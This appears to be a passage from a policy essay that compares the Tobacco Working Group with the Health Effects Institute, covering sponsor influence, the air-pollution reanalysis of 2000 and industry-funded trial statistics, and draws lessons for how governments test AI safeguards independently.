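In 1973 the government gave the group a formal charter, quoted in SourceWatch's *NCI Tobacco Working Group*. The group was to seek ways to develop a less hazardous cigarette and "other methods to decrease the smoking hazard". That wording allowed research on helping people quit, but Baker and Gori recalled almost no work except on the cigarette.

Gori blamed the end of the program on Joseph Califano, President Carter's health secretary, who replaced the search for a safer cigarette with a campaign against smoking. *Between Prevention and Therapy* (Cantor 2012), a history of the nutrition program that Gori also ran, describes additional pressures. Carter wanted fewer advisory committees, and the cancer institute was short of money. In February 1977, Gori and his nutrition advisers bypassed their superiors and complained to Carter about their funding. In April, the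 institute's acting director cut Gori's advisory committees, including the one on tobacco. He denied that this was retribution, though commentators saw a connection.

In August 1978 Gori and a colleague published estimates of how many cigarettes of each brand a person could smoke without exceeding critical levels of six toxic substances. *The Washington Post* reported that the two men had identified tolerable cigarettes, which angered Gori's superiors as well as Califano and the Surgeon General. By September Gori had lost control of his programs.

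Gori left the government in 1980 for a research post endowed by the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and later worked as a consultant in its legal cases. Cantor puts the endowment at $400,000, while Gori remembered $1 million. Because the money came after his government work, it doesn't prove that the industry had bought his earlier opinions. But an official who can expect such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and the same worry applies to AI testers.

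The program ended because the government changed its mind about the goal, without anyone having to show that the companies had distorted a result. The group could have reported every measurement accurately and still worked on the wrong question, because it had agreed at the start to look for a better cigarette.

Later committees handled the industry's expertise in different ways. *Tobacco Company Efforts* describes two Canadian committees on safer cigarettes that included company scientists, who held at least three of the ten seats in 1996. The committees' reports printed industry dissents directly beneath the majority's conclusions, and some of the dissents disputed widely accepted facts. When the US Food and Drug Administration commissioned a similar report, company scientists could give the committee information but could not join it. That seems a better arrangement, because a committee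 can ask company scientists how a filter works without giving them a vote on what to investigate.

### The Health Effects Institute

The EPA and the American car industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study the effects of vehicle emissions, fuels and other sources of air pollution. The EPA writes rules that cost the car makers money, so each side had reason to distrust research that the other had paid for alone. A federal grant record published by HigherGov, a database of government spending, explains how the institute now turns its sponsors' concerns into research:

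1. It consults the EPA, the industry and others, and writes a five-year plan.
2. About once a year it invites scientists to propose studies on topics from the plan, and independent experts assess the proposals.
3. A research committee chooses the studies and supervises them. The board of directors checks how the committee made its choices and gives final approval.
4. A review committee examines each finished report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
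5. The institute publishes the report and the commentary.

Under these rules a car maker can argue that a subject deserves attention, but it can't choose the scientist. Nor can it suppress an unwelcome result like the one from the beagles, because every funded study must lead to a report. A separate committee judges the studies, which helps because the research committee may grow attached to the ones it has chosen.

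The rules protect a study under way better than they protect the choice of subjects. Both sponsors help identify the research needs in the five-year plan, and a subject left out of the plan will attract no proposals. The sponsors' interests partly balance each other, because the EPA needs evidence strong enough to support its rules and the car makers want to know if that evidence is weak. But both might be reluctant to reopen a standard that the EPA had spent years defending and the car makers had already paid to meet.

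The promise to publish is also qualified. According to the grant record, results will be free "to the fullest extent possible", which is reasonable where a study uses private medical records but leaves the institute some discretion.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded the institute $15 million over five years, during which the institute expects to fund 20 to 40 studies. Even if all the EPA's money went to those studies, each would get $375,000 to $750,000 on average, so the industry's contribution matters. The government has already committed the full $15 million, so the institute's funding is more secure than the US center's annual budget, although an agency can still try to cancel a grant.

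The same record lists the EPA's goals for the award, which include clean air, restoring "American energy dominance" and bringing back jobs in the car industry. These labels may have no effect on which studies the committees choose, but they show that public money can come with an agenda too.

The Health Effects Institute thanks its government and industry sponsors in its *New Report on Air Quality Trends Associated with Unconventional Oil & Gas* for helping to keep its work credible, independent and impartial. The institute had a chance to demonstrate these qualities in the late 1990s, when two air pollution studies became the subject of a large dispute.

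### The reanalysis of 2000

The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults and compared death rates in cities with cleaner and dirtier air, adjusting for smoking, weight, exposures at work and other personal risks. *Particulate Matter Air Pollution* reports that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted cities than in the least polluted, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 47%. A second study matched pollution data from 151 metropolitan areas with deaths among people in a large American Cancer Society survey. It also found more deaths where there were more fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter small enough to get deep into the lungs.

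The EPA set standards for fine particles in 1997, and *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* notes that the two studies have greatly influenced how these particles are regulated. Anyone who would have to pay for cleaner air had good reason to ask whether the studies' results were sound.

The main worry with such studies is that polluted cities differ from clean ones in other ways. Suppose that poor people die at twice the rate of everyone else, and that 20% of the people in the cleanest city are poor. The average death rate there is then 1.2 times the rate among people who are not poor. For poverty alone to produce a rate 26% higher in the dirtiest city, the average there would have to be

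1.2 × 1.26 ≈ 1.51

times that rate, which means that 51% of its people would have to be poor. One factor is unlikely to explain the whole result, but several smaller ones might do so together. A critic could settle the matter only with detailed data on the participants, and researchers can't simply post the medical histories of half a million people for anyone to download.

The Health Effects Institute had the studies reanalyzed to check for bias and to see whether the results depended on the original researchers' choice of statistical model. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* describes the purpose as resolving a major dispute over the validity of the Cancer Society result.

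For the Cancer Society study, the new analysts combined data on individuals with data on the areas where they lived. They first estimated how the risk of death differed between cities after adjusting for each person's smoking, age and other characteristics. They then tested whether those differences followed pollution, while allowing for unmeasured differences between cities. They also added local factors such as education, income, poverty and unemployment, and found that these did not account for the link between pollution and deaths.

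Later follow-ups supported the earlier findings. *Long-term particulate matter exposure and mortality* gives results for both groups through 1998. For every additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air, deaths were 16% higher in the Six Cities study and 6% higher in the Cancer Society study. Researchers therefore still disagree more about the size of the effect than about its existence.

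A reanalysis can expose a mistaken calculation or a fragile assumption, but if the original researchers measured pollution in the wrong places, new analysts using the same measurements will repeat the error. A reanalysis still gives the losing side of an argument fewer grounds to object, particularly when an institute that both sides fund has arranged it.

The institute also published enough detail for outsiders to use the results in ways it hadn't planned. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* uses figures on secondhand smoke from an appendix to defend its author's own disputed finding that such smoke has little effect on mortality. The reanalysis was about air pollution, so this reading of the appendix is open to question. But others can check it against the same tables, which nobody can do with the unpublished beagle study.

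### How much a sponsor's money matters

The best evidence on company funding comes from medicine, where thousands of clinical trials report who paid for them. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, has examined the question repeatedly. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that Cochrane's 2017 review covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, and that its results agreed with earlier reviews. One of those earlier reviews, summarized in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, found that trials with industry sponsors were more likely to report that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to recommend the treatment overall.

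*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an idea of the size of the effect, based on 409 prominent trials with at least some industry funding.

| Trials | Favored the sponsor's treatment |
|---|---|
| Industry paid for everything | 279 of 303 (92%) |
| Industry shared the cost | 85 of 106 (80%) |
| At least one author worked in industry | 301 of 329 (91%) |
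| No author worked in industry | 63 of 80 (79%) |

The paper compares full and partial industry funding using an odds ratio of 2.9, which can easily mislead because the chance of a favorable result rose by much less, from 80% with partial funding to 92% with full funding. When industry paid for everything, there were 279 favorable results and 24 others, or odds of about 11.6 to 1. When it shared the cost, the odds were about 4 to 1, and 11.6 divided by 4 is 2.9.

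Bias is only one possible reason for the gap. A company usually pays for a large trial after smaller ones have gone well, so it may be good at choosing drugs that work. It may also test its drug against a weak competitor, which can make the conclusion unhelpful even if every measurement is correct. Readers could seldom investigate for themselves, because the paper classed the data as available to others in only five of the 409 trials. Companies evidently find it much easier to publish full protocols, the written plans for the trials, which were available for 359.

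These percentages don't carry over to government tests of AI models. A drug trial asks whether a product beats an alternative, so it is clear which result the sponsor wants. A company's preferred result in a safeguard test is less clear, because the company may welcome a private report of a jailbreak but not want it published later. The kind of influence also differs. Taxpayers fund the UK institute's testing, and the company money it accepts goes to outside researchers, so it depends on companies mainly for access. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that much less is known about industry funding even in basic medical research.

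There are also too few published AI evaluations to measure the effect directly. Suppose researchers wanted to detect the same gap, 92% favorable results against 80%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about

7.84 × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.12<sup>2</sup> ≈ 127

evaluations in each group. The US center had completed more than 40 by May 2026 and published only some of them. The medical evidence is a good reason to ask who paid for an AI evaluation and who controlled access, but it can't tell a reader how far to discount the answer.

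### Which arrangements could work for AI

The two public health bodies differed on almost every point that affects independence.

| | Tobacco Working Group | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Government and company scientists planned the research together and avoided the link between smoking and cancer | Sponsors help shape a five-year plan; a research committee chooses the studies |
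| Money | The government paid for the research; companies contributed expertise | The EPA and industry both pay |
| Data | Companies shared chemistry and manufacturing knowledge but not biology | Funded scientists collect or analyze data; the reanalysis used data on individuals |
| Publication | At least one large study never appeared | A report and a commentary for every funded study |
| Use of results | Companies decided which cigarettes to sell | The EPA can use the evidence when it sets standards |

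The source of funding is a poor guide to which body was more independent. The government paid for the tobacco research, but the companies strongly influenced its direction because they sat on the committee and had knowledge nobody else could supply. The Health Effects Institute takes money directly from industry but keeps industry out of the most important decisions.

Government work on AI safeguards partly resembles the search for a safer cigarette. A team that spends months helping a company repair its classifiers will naturally focus on improving them, and may stop asking whether the company should release the model at all. However, by 1968 the evidence against cigarettes was strong and the companies would not accept it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published serious criticisms of their own models. The AI companies' customers also benefit far more from the product than smokers did.

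An AI version of the Health Effects Institute would be well suited to funding research on how chatbots affect lonely people or what AI does to employment, because governments and companies both have a stake in the answers, which take years to find. It would be far too slow to test new models, since a body that invites proposals once a year can't examine a model that its developer replaces within three months.

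It would also need access from companies, not just money. Scientists can measure exhaust beside a road without asking a car maker, but they can't study an unreleased model or the records of private conversations without the developer's permission. The companies would have to promise this access when they joined, before anyone knew which studies the research committee would choose.

The reanalysis would be easier to copy. For example, the UK institute and Anthropic could let a separate team examine the complete records of the sabotage tests in confidence, regrade them, and publish its own figures.
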